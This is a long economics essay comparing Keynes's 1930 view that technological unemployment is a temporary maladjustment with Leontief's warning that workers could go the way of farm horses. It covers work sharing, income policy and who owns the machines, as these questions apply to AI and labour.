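# Keynes's optimism and Leontief's horse analogy on the future of human labour

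## What Keynes meant by a temporary phase of maladjustment

In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes described unemployment caused by machines as a temporary problem on the way to abundance. In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, warned that computers could replace workers in production as tractors had replaced farm horses. Neither man had seen anything like today's AI, but writers on AI still quote them, often together, because the two views seem to represent the best and worst that could happen to human labour.

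Some writers, however, present both Keynes and Leontief as pessimists. In VoxEU's *The race between machines and humans*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo quote Keynes on the "new disease" of technological unemployment next to Leontief on horses, as two predictions of calamity. *More than programming?* (2023), a paper on AI and work, likewise counts Keynes among those who wrongly warned of mass unemployment. Neither piece quotes Keynes's next paragraph, where he calls the disease "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Readers who do get that far tend to take "temporary" to cover more than Keynes meant.

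### The essay and its setting

Keynes (1883–1946) is best known for *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). His biographer Skidelsky writes in *Labour's Paradise Lost* that the book gave governments the intellectual tools to counter unemployment in slumps. The essay on machines is earlier and much shorter, and it began as a talk. According to the editorial note in Keynes's *Collected Writings*, he first gave it in 1928 to several small societies, including the Essay Society of Winchester College, a boys' school, and the Political Economy Club at Cambridge. He expanded his notes into a lecture at Madrid in June 1930 and published the result in two instalments that October in the weekly *Nation and Athenaeum*. By then the slump had arrived, and the printed version opens by attacking the resulting gloom.

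In the printed text of *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes uses the word "temporary" for technological unemployment, and he had begun giving the essay as a talk before the crash of 1929. Wooldridge (2026), in *AI is proving a 100-year-old prediction true*, sums up his answer differently, as a claim that the Depression would prove a temporary blip. Keynes did expect prosperity to resume, but commentators disagree about how far he separated the Depression from technological unemployment. Skidelsky credits him with a clean distinction, while Jespersen, in *Keynes in transition*, thinks that in 1930 Keynes still saw technological unemployment as the cause of the slump. The essay's opening supports something in between. There Keynes lists several strains at once: technological unemployment, as technical efficiency rose faster than industry could absorb the labour it released;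 living standards that had improved a little too quickly; and a banking system that was keeping interest rates too high.

### A race between two rates

Keynes defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises because people discover ways of economising on labour faster than they find new uses for it. On this account, even a modest improvement can cause a good deal of unemployment if new work is slow to appear, and a burst of invention causes none if new work appears just as fast.

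Keynes thought that within his lifetime agriculture, mining and manufacture might need only a quarter of the human effort they had been using. Suppose those industries employ a million people. If output stays the same, 750,000 of them are no longer needed. If customers buy four times as much, all of them keep their jobs. If customers buy twice as much, half a million stay and half a million must look elsewhere, and how long they remain unemployed depends on how quickly other industries hire them. The current debate about AI involves similar questions. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that it comes down to two disputes, one over how fast AI will advance and spread, the other over how strongly and quickly it will create new jobs.

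A new use for labour must also be worth paying for. Economists call the value that one more worker adds to output the marginal product of labour, a term Keynes did not use in the essay. (Textbooks often keep this term for the physical quantity and give the money value a longer name.) Macmillan's *Competitive Labor Demand* gives the example of a grower who sells produce at $10 a unit. The last worker hired adds 15 units, worth $150, so the grower will pay that worker up to $150. Each further worker usually adds less than the one before. In a table in OpenStax's *The Theory of Labor Markets*, the first worker adds $16 of value, the second $12, the third $8 and the fourth $4, so at a wage of $8 the firm hires three. Displaced workers therefore find new work when somebody has a task for them in which their marginal product at least covers the wage.

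The second term is the real wage, the wage measured by what it can buy. If pay stays at $150 a day while prices halve, the real wage doubles. Machines can raise real wages by making goods cheaper or by making each worker's labour more valuable, and over the long run they have raised them greatly. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek describes a pre-industrial world in which land was scarce and population grew until labour's marginal product had fallen to subsistence level. Since the Industrial Revolution, output in the advanced countries has grown about twenty-fold, and labour's marginal product has risen in parallel because labour had become the scarce factor. The first part of this rise had already happened when Keynes wrote, and he assumed it would continue.

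### A century of compound growth

Keynes began his case for the future by arguing that the ordinary person's standard of life in the civilised parts of the world had hardly changed from about 2000 BC to the early eighteenth century. The best periods were perhaps twice as good as the worst. He attributed this to a lack of important technical inventions and a failure to accumulate capital. Once both arrived, he held, average living standards in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold, despite enormous population growth.

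He then projected each of them forward. Capital growing by 2 per cent a year increases by about half in twenty years and, by his reckoning, seven and a half times in a hundred (the exact figure is about 7.2). For technical efficiency he thought it safe to assume growth of more than 1 per cent a year. This was cautious, since he had just cited American factories, where output per head rose 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925, or nearly 6 per cent a year. He predicted from these assumptions that by 2030 the standard of life in progressive countries would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930, which requires average growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) points out that Keynes did not foresee AI completing the automation of labour; he based his prediction on compound interest and steadily rising productivity.

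Keynes did not show how he got from the two growth rates to his prediction, but a modern rule of thumb gives a fair idea. Under this rule, output per head grows at the rate of efficiency growth plus about a third of the growth rate of capital per head. With efficiency growing at 1 per cent, capital at 2 per cent and a constant population, output per head rises by about 1.7 per cent a year, or a little over fivefold in a century, which is well within his range. If population also grows by 1 per cent a year, the same capital has to equip more people, and the increase falls just short of fourfold. His prediction therefore depends partly on his assumption of no important increase in population.

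To consider whether people eight times richer would still want more, Keynes divided needs into two classes. Absolute needs are those people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs are those whose satisfaction lifts them above their neighbours. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since the general level rises as everyone tries to get above it. But he thought absolute needs could be met, perhaps quite soon, in the sense that people would prefer to give their further energies to non-economic purposes. They could still have unmet desires, as long as they valued an extra hour of freedom more than an extra hour's pay. He therefore concluded that "the economic problem", by which he meant the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or within sight of solution within a hundred years.

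This step in Keynes's argument can be challenged over relative needs. If most of what people buy once they are comfortable serves to keep up with or outdo others, they may go on working long hours however much they earn. Keynes saw this possibility and simply judged that most people would not.

### What was temporary and what was not

The distinction between needs also changes how the race between the two rates ends. Keynes's talk of "growing-pains" and readjustment suggests that he expected the discovery of new uses for labour to catch up to some extent with the saving of labour, but he gave no argument for this. His view also didn't require the catching up to go on for ever, because once absolute needs are met, people have less reason to look for new uses for labour. Machines would go on saving work, and the total amount of it would shrink. Keynes expected this decline in work to last,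 and thought the temporary problem was unemployment, in which some people are idle against their will while others work full hours.

Work sharing, which spreads the remaining work over more people, connects the two. Keynes wanted to make what work there was "as widely shared as possible", and suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He set no date for this, although Skidelsky and many others read it as a prediction for about the present that has failed on hours but roughly succeeded on national income.

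The same fall in total working hours can come from shortening everyone's week or from putting some people out of work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, reports one prominent economist's remark that 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. Taking two days out of five from everybody removes as much work as taking all five days from two people in every five. Measured against a forty-hour week, Keynes's fifteen hours would remove 62.5 per cent of all work, which would become the unemployment rate if the remaining work were not shared. Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, argues that even an enormous surge in productivity need not mean mass job loss, because countries can shorten the working week and the working year.

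The two are very different for the people concerned, and pay is a large part of the difference. A worker who goes from forty hours to fifteen needs an hourly real wage about 2.7 times as high to keep the same income. Shorter hours also use up some of the growth. If hours fall from forty to fifteen, the same rule of thumb gives a standard of life only about 2.7 times as high after a century of 1 per cent annual efficiency growth. Efficiency would have to grow by roughly 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year to allow both the short week and the fourfold-to-eightfold gain. "More than 1 per cent" leaves room for that, but the combination is a good deal more demanding than either forecast by itself.

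Keynes wanted work to be shared mainly because he worried that people would be bored without it. He thought that for ages to come everybody would need to do some work to be contented, and that three hours a day would satisfy "the old Adam in most of us". He took incomes for granted, whereas present-day advocates of work sharing mostly want to protect people's jobs and incomes.

### The limits of his optimism

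Keynes wrote that no country and no people could look forward to the age of leisure "without a dread", because people had been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy. He argued that evolution had fitted human impulses to the struggle to subsist, and that success in that struggle would deprive people of their traditional purpose within a few decades. He thought a general "nervous breakdown" was possible, like those he believed were already common among the wives of well-to-do men, who had lost their usual tasks to wealth and found nothing amusing to replace them. He saw the idle rich as the first people to try the life of leisure that awaited everyone, and thought most of them had failed disastrously. He expected everyone else to do better with practice.

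The forecast was conditional, too. Jespersen draws attention to the word "possibilities" in the title and takes it to mean that Keynes regarded the outcome as open. The conclusion about the economic problem assumes no important wars as well as no important increase in population, and near the end Keynes named four things that would govern the pace of progress:

- the power to control population;
- the determination to avoid wars and civil dissensions;
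- the willingness to leave to science the matters that properly belong to it;
- the rate at which capital accumulates, which depends on the margin between production and consumption.

The last, he added, would look after itself given the first three.

The list does not include who owns the machines. Keynes mentioned distribution once, when he looked forward to discarding the customs and practices that govern the distribution of wealth and of economic rewards. He wanted to keep them until abundance arrived, "however distasteful and unjust" they might be, because they were so useful in promoting the accumulation of capital. He wrote that avarice and usury must remain our gods for at least another hundred years.

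His favourite illustration of compound interest also leaves out how the gains are shared. He traced Britain's foreign investments, worth about £4 billion in 1930, to some £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth put into the Levant Company out of the treasure Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580, left to grow at 3¼ per cent. (The exact calculation gives about £2.9 billion.) Keynes said these investments yield "us" an income, half of which "we" bring home and enjoy, but most of the income went to the people who held the investments. He generalised in the same way in his prediction for 2030, supposing that all of us would be eight times better off "on the average". That average would be the same whether the gains reached every household or only the households that owned the capital.

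## Leontief's argument that workers could go the way of horses

Keynes assumed that people would still have incomes once machines did most of the work. Leontief did not, because most people live on wages and he expected computers to reduce what employers would pay for labour. He grew up in St Petersburg, taught at Harvard from 1932 to 1975 (Hagemann, *Leontief and his German period*, 2021), and won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis. This technique lists how much labour and how much of every other industry's product each industry needs to make its own.

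### The fall in the number of horses

The census counts in USDA's *Horses and Mules* show the collapse behind Leontief's horse analogy:

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) | Change since previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.6 | |
| 1910 | 24.1 | +12% |
| 1920 | 25.2 | +5% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −26% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −45% |
| 1959 | 3.0 | −61% |

The enumerators worked in different months from one census to the next, so small changes mean little, but the fall after 1920 is far too large for the timing to matter.

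Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, gives the main reasons why tractors replaced horses and mules. Tractors worked faster, and a 1943 study in the South found that they cut operating costs per acre by as much as half for some jobs. Horses and mules remained in use longest in the Southeast, where labour was cheap and many cotton and tobacco plots were too small to justify buying a tractor, but even there they did little work. About two-thirds of the American farms that still used work animals in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year, so demand for the animals' work had fallen further than their numbers.

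Many of the animals went to slaughter. By Csorba's figures, the number killed for animal food in federally inspected plants between 1948 and 1958 equalled about 40 per cent of the number that disappeared from farms. Owners could also breed fewer foals. The horse population therefore shrank to fit demand, and horses did not stay unemployed for long. A human population does not adjust in this way, so a similar fall in demand for human work would mean lower wages or lost jobs.

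### From muscle to mind

Leontief set out his argument in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), a National Academy of Engineering volume. The website Fabius Maximus has reposted the text. He had already made parts of the argument in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), an article based on his testimony to Congress.

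Leontief first explained why machines had been good for workers so far. Steam engines and later machines took over physical exertion, but people still had to control them, and the more powerful and intricate the machinery became, the more mental work it took to control. Employers competed for this mental work and so bid up real wages. Workers took part of the gain as shorter hours, which Leontief called voluntary technological unemployment. According to his 1979 article, the average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. After that it hardly changed, and he took this as a warning that technological unemployment might become involuntary, with people losing jobs they wanted to keep. The plateau is weak evidence by itself, since workers may have preferred more goods to more free time.

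His second premise was that computers replace mental work just as engines replaced physical work. When physical work lost its value, people could earn a living from mental work, but if that loses its value too, they have no obvious third kind of work to turn to. Leontief expected the competitive forces that had raised wages and labour's share of national income to start lowering both.

He then said that a machine can in principle replace anyone who does a job by following specific instructions. An employer will make the change, however, only when the machine is also cheaper. In 1979 he had expected computers to take over simple mental tasks before harder ones, with less skilled workers often, though not always, replaced first.

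Leontief next rejected the premise, held by many economists, that a worker who loses a job in one industry will necessarily find one in another, perhaps after retraining. He replied that the same could have been said of horses, and it would have been false. His reply is logically sound, because a single counterexample defeats a general law that displaced labour always finds a new use. But it doesn't show that displaced workers will fail to find new jobs, only that they aren't guaranteed to find them.

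Farming provides a counterexample to Leontief's analogy. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, agriculture employed 25 to 30 per cent of American workers in the early 1930s and only 2 to 3 per cent by 1982. Mechanisation displaced farm workers as well as horses, but most of the people who left farming found other work.

Leontief knew that workers had moved to other work before, and called such movements "lateral shifts". As incomes rise, customers spend a growing share of them on services, and businesses buy in services they used to provide for themselves. He gave two reasons why this would not protect workers indefinitely. Computers were replacing mental work in services even faster than in the old smokestack industries, and the shift had to slow down once services made up 60, 70 or even 90 per cent of output. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because workers could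 still move from old services to new ones even if services made up all of output. According to Conversable Economist, the long essay Leontief wrote for *Scientific American* in 1982 contains very little about new industries.

He also doubted that investment would create enough jobs. In 1979 he estimated that creating one more job took $20,000 of investment, up from perhaps $10,000 twenty years earlier, and would easily take $50,000 or more in another twenty years, even with inflation under control. A member of his research team had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and needed fewer than fifty men per shift.

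Keynes described a race between saving labour and finding new uses for it. Hans Neisser, who had worked with Leontief at the Kiel Institute of World Economics around 1930, described much the same race in 1942, in which technical progress displaces workers and capital accumulation reabsorbs them. Hagemann quotes Neisser's conclusion that theory alone cannot predict which will prevail. Leontief predicted that displacement ultimately would, although his premises establish only that it could.

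### Oats, wages and the upkeep floor

Letting wages fall until employers hire again is a familiar remedy for unemployment. Leontief accepted that lower wages could delay the replacement of workers by machines, and sometimes had, just as smaller rations of oats could have kept horses on farms a little longer. But he expected machines to improve without limit, while wages and rations can fall only to the upkeep floor, the least that will keep a worker or a horse alive and working.

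Suppose a horse costs $100 a year to keep and could survive on $60, while a tractor does the same work for $90. The farmer can keep the horse competitive for now by cutting its ration to $85. But if the tractor's cost falls by 10 per cent a year, it reaches $59 after four years, which is less than the horse needs to survive. A hardier horse that could live on $30 would be replaced after eleven years. In terms of marginal product, the tractor's cost is the most the horse's work can be worth to the farmer, who replaces the horse once that value falls below the cost of keeping it alive.

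Leontief claimed more than he needed, because machines do not have to improve without limit. Their cost only has to fall below the floor. But his argument also assumes, without proof, that the machine competes for everything the horse or worker could usefully do. If the horse in the example could earn $70 a year at some task the tractor cannot do, it would still be worth keeping even though the tractor ploughs more cheaply.

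The wage floor for humans is also harder to locate. Leontief wrote that the limits on cutting wages are narrow and "very sensitive indeed", which suggests a floor well above starvation. People with savings, relatives or benefits to fall back on can turn down very low pay, and minimum-wage laws forbid employers to offer it. But cheaper food and housing would lower the money wage a person needs to live on.

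Leontief sometimes denied that wage cuts could even delay mechanisation. In an April 1983 newsletter piece, quoted by Conversable Economist, he said that a farmer could not have postponed the change to tractors by feeding his horses less. In 1979 he had written that a drastic general wage cut would temporarily stop the adoption of labour-saving machines, but that in many operations even "dirt-cheap labor" could not compete with them. These statements are compatible if wage cuts could close the cost gap between workers and machines in some jobs but not in others.

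### Why high productivity does not protect workers

Leontief argued that rising output per worker under mechanisation does not show that workers are becoming more valuable, because the figure also rises when machines replace them. His example was a telephone exchange that employs 1,500 operators and replaces its manual switchboards with automatic ones while the number of calls stays the same. If it handles, say, 1.5 million calls a day, each operator accounts for 1,000 calls at the start, 10,000 when 150 operators remain, and 1.5 million when only one remains. When the last operator leaves, the calculation divides by zero and, as Leontief put it, productivity becomes infinitely large.

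The figure is a misleading average because it divides all the calls, including those connected by machines, by the number of operators. An employer deciding whether to hire looks at the marginal product of one more operator, which is close to zero in a fully automatic exchange. Leontief calculated the same kind of average for farming in his 1979 article. Dividing a constant harvest by a falling number of horses makes horses look more and more productive, and dividing it by a rising number of tractors makes tractors look less productive, while tractors were in fact replacing horses.

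Leontief was right that rising output per worker does not prove that labour is safe. But the number of telephone operators falls to zero in his example partly because he held the number of calls constant. The National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987) describes a study of Bell Canada by the economists Denny and Fuss. Between 1952 and 1972, as customers began to dial long-distance calls themselves, the company needed less labour for each unit of output, especially in the least skilled occupations. Employment in the four occupations they examined still grew, because output grew faster than the need for labour per unit fell.

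Output has to grow a great deal to offset a large saving in labour. By Leontief's account, a million long-distance calls took several thousand American operators around 1949 and only a few dozen in 1979. The number of calls would have had to rise about a hundredfold to employ the same number of operators.

### The exceptions Leontief allowed

Leontief did not think that people would share the fate of horses in every respect. "But human beings are not horses", he wrote in 1979, adding that they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. People can use these abilities to change the rules, although neither guarantees anyone a job. Leontief hoped that voters would use this power to share out both work and income.

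In 1983 he made a different kind of exception for creative imagination, which seemed to him the one faculty machines could not replace. AI has since put this in doubt. He considered imagination essential to art, science and leadership, and particularly to entrepreneurship. But he thought that only a relatively few outstanding people win wide recognition for their imagination, and that for everyone else it would mainly enrich private life. The exception therefore saves few paid jobs, even if machines never acquire creative imagination.

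Many workers fall somewhere between people who follow specific instructions and outstanding creators. A plumber working on unfamiliar pipes or a nurse calming a frightened patient uses judgement that nobody has fully written down. Leontief addressed such jobs only through his general expectation that machines would take on increasingly complex mental work, although how widely his horse analogy applies depends heavily on these jobs.

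### A forecast for the year 2000

Leontief also tried to measure the effect of computers on American jobs. He and the economist Faye Duchin, at New York University, wrote the Institute for Economic Analysis report *The impacts of automation on employment, 1963-2000* (1984) and then the book *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986). Duchin explains in *Monographs* that they built scenarios of technological change from case studies of each major form of automation.

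In basic input-output analysis, *x* is the output of every industry, *y* is final demand (what final buyers take), and *A* is the table of inputs that each industry needs per unit of output. Output has to cover both industries' inputs and final demand, so *x* = *Ax* + *y*, which gives *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying each industry's output by the labour it needs per unit and adding the results gives total employment. To estimate the effect of computers, the researcher changes the input and labour requirements, keeps final demand the same and compares total employment before and after. Hagemann notes that Leontief and Duchin's model covered 89 sectors and 53 occupations and also calculated investment, so it included the workers who would build the new machines.

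Suppose an insurer needs 50 clerks to handle its policies. With computers it needs 30, and making and maintaining the computers takes another 8 workers. The same number of policies now requires 38 people instead of 50.

Leontief and Duchin concluded that computers would leave employment across the whole economy in 2000 about 8 to 12 per cent below what the same output would require with unchanged technology. The number of jobs could still rise, and the estimate is not a forecast of 8 to 12 per cent unemployment. If the output of 2000 would have taken 150 million people to produce with the old technology, the estimate implies 132 to 138 million jobs, far more than the 99.5 million Americans at work in 1982.

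The National Academies panel objected that the forecast left out how demand would respond to lower prices. In the insurance example, if cheaper policies raised sales by a third, the 38 jobs would become about 51 and the loss would disappear. Hunt and Hunt, in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (1986), likewise argued that it is inappropriate to assume a revolution in offices while holding the growth of demand fixed. They also found that clerical jobs had grown by about 4 million between 1972 and 1982. In finance, clerks had fallen as a share of the workforce, but growth of the industry and the economy outweighed this effect by more than six to one.

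The panel's other main objection was that the study allowed for advances in only one technology. Because the model assumed that farming would progress only through computers, it projected a rise in farm employment by 2000, which the panel found doubtful. This omission makes the forecast less reliable but not necessarily too gloomy, since other labour-saving inventions could have removed more jobs. The panel also thought that the evidence on displacement was thin and that the assumed spread of computers was rapid.

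Leontief and Duchin reached a milder conclusion than the horse analogy might suggest. According to the publisher's description of their book, they concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy moved smoothly to the new technologies.

In 2000 about 137 million Americans had jobs, according to the government's household survey, and unemployment averaged 4 per cent. The share of adults in work had risen from about 58 per cent in 1982 to about 64 per cent. These figures are evidence against steadily rising unemployment, but they can't directly test the 8 to 12 per cent estimate, because nobody can observe how many workers it would have taken to produce the output of 2000 with the old technology.

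Growth up to 2000 also does not settle the longer argument, for which Leontief gave no date. USDA figures show that the number of horses and mules on farms rose at every census from 1840, when it was 4.3 million, to 1920. Part of the increase came from settling new farmland, but it continued through eighty years of railways and steam engines, and ended when a new machine could do the horses' remaining work more cheaply.

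## Where Keynes and Leontief agree, and who shares the gains

Writers who compare Keynes with Leontief disagree about which side Keynes is on. The free-market Adam Smith Institute, in *Misunderstanding Keynes really isn't a good idea*, finds Keynes's phrase "temporary phase of maladjustment" reassuring. It argues that technological unemployment is always temporary, that free markets get through it faster than planned economies, and that governments should therefore not intervene. The first claim has some support in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, but the other two have none. Keynes blamed part of the trouble on a monetary system that kept interest rates too high, and he attacked reactionaries who thought economic life too precarious for experiments. The economist Jörg Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, also warns against reading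 Keynes's remark that capital accumulation would look after itself as support for laissez-faire.

Keynes expected machines to reduce the need for labour and welcomed the prospect, but other writers put him among the worriers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, list him with Karl Marx among those who thought new technologies likely to replace workers. According to The Daily Economy's *Why Keynes Would Have Feared AI — and Why We Shouldn't*, he feared that government would have to help displaced workers find meaning. Keynes did dread the adjustment to leisure, but he gave government no such task and recommended only "mild preparations", such as encouraging the arts of life.

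Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude in their VoxEU column that both men were wrong because new tasks for people appeared as fast as machines took over old ones. In Keynes's case, this counts more against his hopeful forecast of a short working week than against any prediction of doom. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested billions in AI, argues that new work keeps appearing because human wants are not fixed. In *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*, Lichtenberg (2026) illustrates the firm's argument with Keynes's failed forecast of a fifteen-hour week.

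Leontief is also hard to classify as an optimist or a pessimist. Acemoglu and Restrepo quote him, in a passage they date to 1952, as doubting that new industries could employ everybody who wants a job. *More than programming?* describes an article he wrote that year as somewhat optimistic that shorter working weeks and changes in income distribution would let the economy adapt. Both descriptions can be right, because he was pessimistic about the demand for labour but fairly hopeful about how a society could respond.

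### Less work, more widely shared

Keynes and Leontief agreed that production would need less human labour, and both wanted people to share the work that remained. Keynes suggested three-hour shifts. In his 1983 chapter, which Fabius Maximus reposted, Leontief proposed shorter days, fewer working days a week, longer holidays, earlier retirement and longer schooling.

Neither Keynes nor Leontief wanted to hold back the use of machines. Leontief rejected a proposal to favour production methods that use more labour, calling it "Luddite medicine" that would do more harm than the disease.

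Leontief was more cheerful than Keynes about leisure. Keynes thought most of the idle rich had failed disastrously at using it. Leontief pointed out that idleness did not seem to have demoralised the upper classes of Victorian England. Some of them hunted or went into politics, and others produced great poetry and science. He expected the Puritan work ethic to give way gradually to a different attitude.

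### Does wealth turn into leisure by itself?

Their first real disagreement is over whether rising wealth becomes shared leisure without deliberate policy. Keynes expected the change to come gradually, as more and more people were freed from economic necessity. Once this freedom was widespread, he wrote, people's duty to their neighbours would change, and it would still be reasonable to pursue economic gain for others after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself. This is as close as he came to a plan for those left behind, and it relies on private conscience. He did not mention taxes, benefits or laws on working hours.

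People can choose shorter hours only if their hourly pay is high enough, and Leontief did not expect the market to keep it that high. In *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income* (1983), he argued that competitive markets had distributed income favourably only because nineteenth-century technology strengthened the role of labour.

Leontief's evidence was that the American manufacturing week had stopped shrinking in the mid-1940s, at 42 hours. In 1979 he put the 1977 figure at 41.8 hours, even after allowing for longer holidays. Between 1870 and the mid-1940s the week had shortened by about a third of an hour each year. At that pace it would have reached fifteen hours in about 2026, so Keynes's figure was less fanciful than it now looks. If the week had kept shrinking by a constant percentage, which is perhaps a more natural assumption, it would have been about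 25 hours by then.

Leontief thought that Americans would probably have kept shortening their hours if real wages had risen even faster after the war. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, explains the plateau in hours differently. He argues that technology also creates new things people want to buy, and notes that few Americans would settle for the health care or housing of 1982 in exchange for a shorter week. The plateau fits both explanations. But by Leontief's own account, real wages kept rising during it, so growing prosperity does not automatically shorten the week.

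### Hours and incomes since 1930

Keynes's forecast for incomes has held up well. American output per head is about 6.5 times its 1930 level, according to a newsletter from the technology company Valyu, well within his range of four to eight. Because 1930 was already a slump year, the comparison slightly overstates the growth. Bibow writes that America and Western Europe are more than four to eight times richer per head than in 1930.

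The forecast for hours has not. According to the official figures in Econlib's *AI technology and work*, Americans worked an average of 34.2 hours a week in 2024, or 42 if they were full-time, compared with about 47 in Keynes's day. The average has therefore fallen by 27 per cent, whereas a fifteen-hour week would have required a fall of 68 per cent. (*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* gives similar figures for the actual fall but puts Keynes's prediction at 80 per cent, which would imply a starting point of 75 hours.)

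The weekly figure misses much of the leisure people have gained, because they now take more of it at the end of life. Crafts (2022), in *The 15‐Hour Week*, calculates that the hours a person in Britain could expect to have over a lifetime for leisure and work at home rose by 58 per cent between 1931 and 2011. He thinks this is rather more than Keynes would have expected. The gain came from longer lives and much longer retirements, though Crafts adds that the need to save for retirement is a barrier to a fifteen-hour week. Leontief listed earlier retirement as one way to share work. Earlier retirement also depends heavily on public pensions, so people did not gain this leisure simply by growing rich and choosing to work less.

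Differences between rich countries also suggest that policy matters. Bibow notes that Americans work significantly more than Western Europeans, although productivity is similar in the leading economies. He connects the gap with Europe's more generous welfare states, cheaper education and stronger protection for workers, and with America's greater reliance on consumer spending. It is unclear whether such policies cause people to work less, since people who value leisure more may also vote for them. Still, the gap is hard to explain by wealth alone.

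Some economists think that AI could still bring about the short working week. In a discussion that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes, the economist Natasha Sarin was asked for an optimistic scenario in which AI is revolutionary but does not cause mass unemployment. She said AI could reduce the need for labour as a whole, and the world might then move towards something like Keynes's fifteen-hour week. Leontief feared the same fall in the need for labour, because he doubted that the market would share out either the remaining work or the income.

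### Work sharing and income policy

Leontief therefore wanted to combine work sharing with an income policy, which would make up the pay that workers lost through shorter hours.

Leontief explained why employers should not simply raise hourly pay to make up for a shorter week. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 for a forty-hour week, or $25 an hour, and a machine could do the same work for $30 an hour. The employer keeps the worker. If the week falls to thirty hours and weekly pay stays at $1,000, an hour of labour costs $33.33. The machine is now cheaper, so the raise meant to protect the worker leads the employer to replace them. Under his scheme, the employer would pay $750 for the thirty hours and the worker would receive the other $250 from outside the labour market.

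In 1979 he had given a second reason. Wages high enough to make people choose shorter hours would raise labour's share of national income so much that productive investment would fall and growth would slow unacceptably.

If the government raised the $250 through a payroll tax on employers, labour would again cost more than the machine. Leontief wanted the money to come from "other income shares", which in practice means profits, rents and interest. He regarded Social Security, unemployment insurance and Medicare as early forms of such a policy, and admitted that expanding them would be neither easy nor smooth.

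Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that transfers would leave another problem unsolved. When a firm gives a task to AI, the displaced worker earns less, and firms together lose an amount ℓ of that worker's spending. With *N* equal firms, the one that automates keeps all the savings but bears only ℓ/*N* of the lost spending, so it automates more than would be best for the firms as a group.

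In one illustration, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, a displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. At a wage of $100, each automated task saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. If the industry has ten firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss. If each further task is harder to automate than the last, firms in the model automate 1.9 times as many tasks as would maximise their joint profits.

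Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income raises living standards but does not change this incentive, and that giving workers shares in the firms only weakens it. They favour a tax on each automated task. Leontief also worried about lost purchasing power, but he wanted the price of labour to keep reflecting the advantage of machines. In their model that price is misleading because it leaves out the sales other firms lose when one firm automates. The result depends on workers spending more of their income on the industry's products than the owners of capital do, so it would matter less for products that owners buy heavily.

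### Owning, voting and revolting

An income policy needs someone to pay for it and enough political support to make them pay. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that people, unlike horses, have ways to secure both. People can own capital, so they can receive an income from machines that replace them. In many countries they can also vote to redistribute that income, and they can revolt if their governments ignore them.

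Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest that a "robot dividend" could work like their main example, the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund, set up in 1976, invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend. Alaskans approved the constitutional amendment that created it by two to one. The 2014 dividend was $1,884, about an eighth of a year's full-time earnings at the federal minimum wage. Alaska therefore shows that voters can create a shared income from capital, but not that they would vote for one large enough to live on.

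Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that Leontief missed several important differences between humans and horses. But he had named one such difference, the vote, in 1979 and again in 1983, when he imagined horses joining the Republican or Democratic Party. He joked that Congress could then have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget.

Leontief also considered ownership. His 1982 essay for *Scientific American*, which Taylor quotes at length, describes a prosperous Iowa farm family that had mechanised over fifty years. The family worked far fewer hours and may have earned no more from its labour than before, but it lived much better because it owned the machinery. The transition was painless because the same family received both the wages and the profits. Taylor objects that the example leaves out the neighbours, most of whom had given up farming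 by then.

Most workers are more like a farmhand who owns no tractor than like the Iowa family. The *World Inequality Report 2026*, which the World Inequality Lab published in December 2025, estimates that the richest tenth of adults own about three-quarters of the world's wealth and the poorer half owns about 2 per cent.

Who gains from automation can depend on who owns the capital. In a hypothetical economy, ten households each earn $60,000 in wages, and capital earns another $400,000. Automation then doubles total income to $2 million but halves wages. If the households own the capital equally, each one's income doubles from $100,000 to $200,000. If one household owns it all, that household's income rises from $460,000 to $1.73 million, while each of the other nine sees its income fall from $60,000 to $30,000. A transfer of $40,000 to each of the nine would leave them better off than before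 automation, and the owner would still have $1.37 million. The economist Jeffrey Sachs likewise argues in Porter's *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) that market forces alone would not make everybody better off, but redistribution could.

The owner may resist, and concentrated wealth can buy political influence. Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves warn that as wealth becomes more concentrated, power would too. Their recent examples of economic revolt, the Occupy movement and the Greek protests against austerity, are not very encouraging, since austerity in Greece continued for years.

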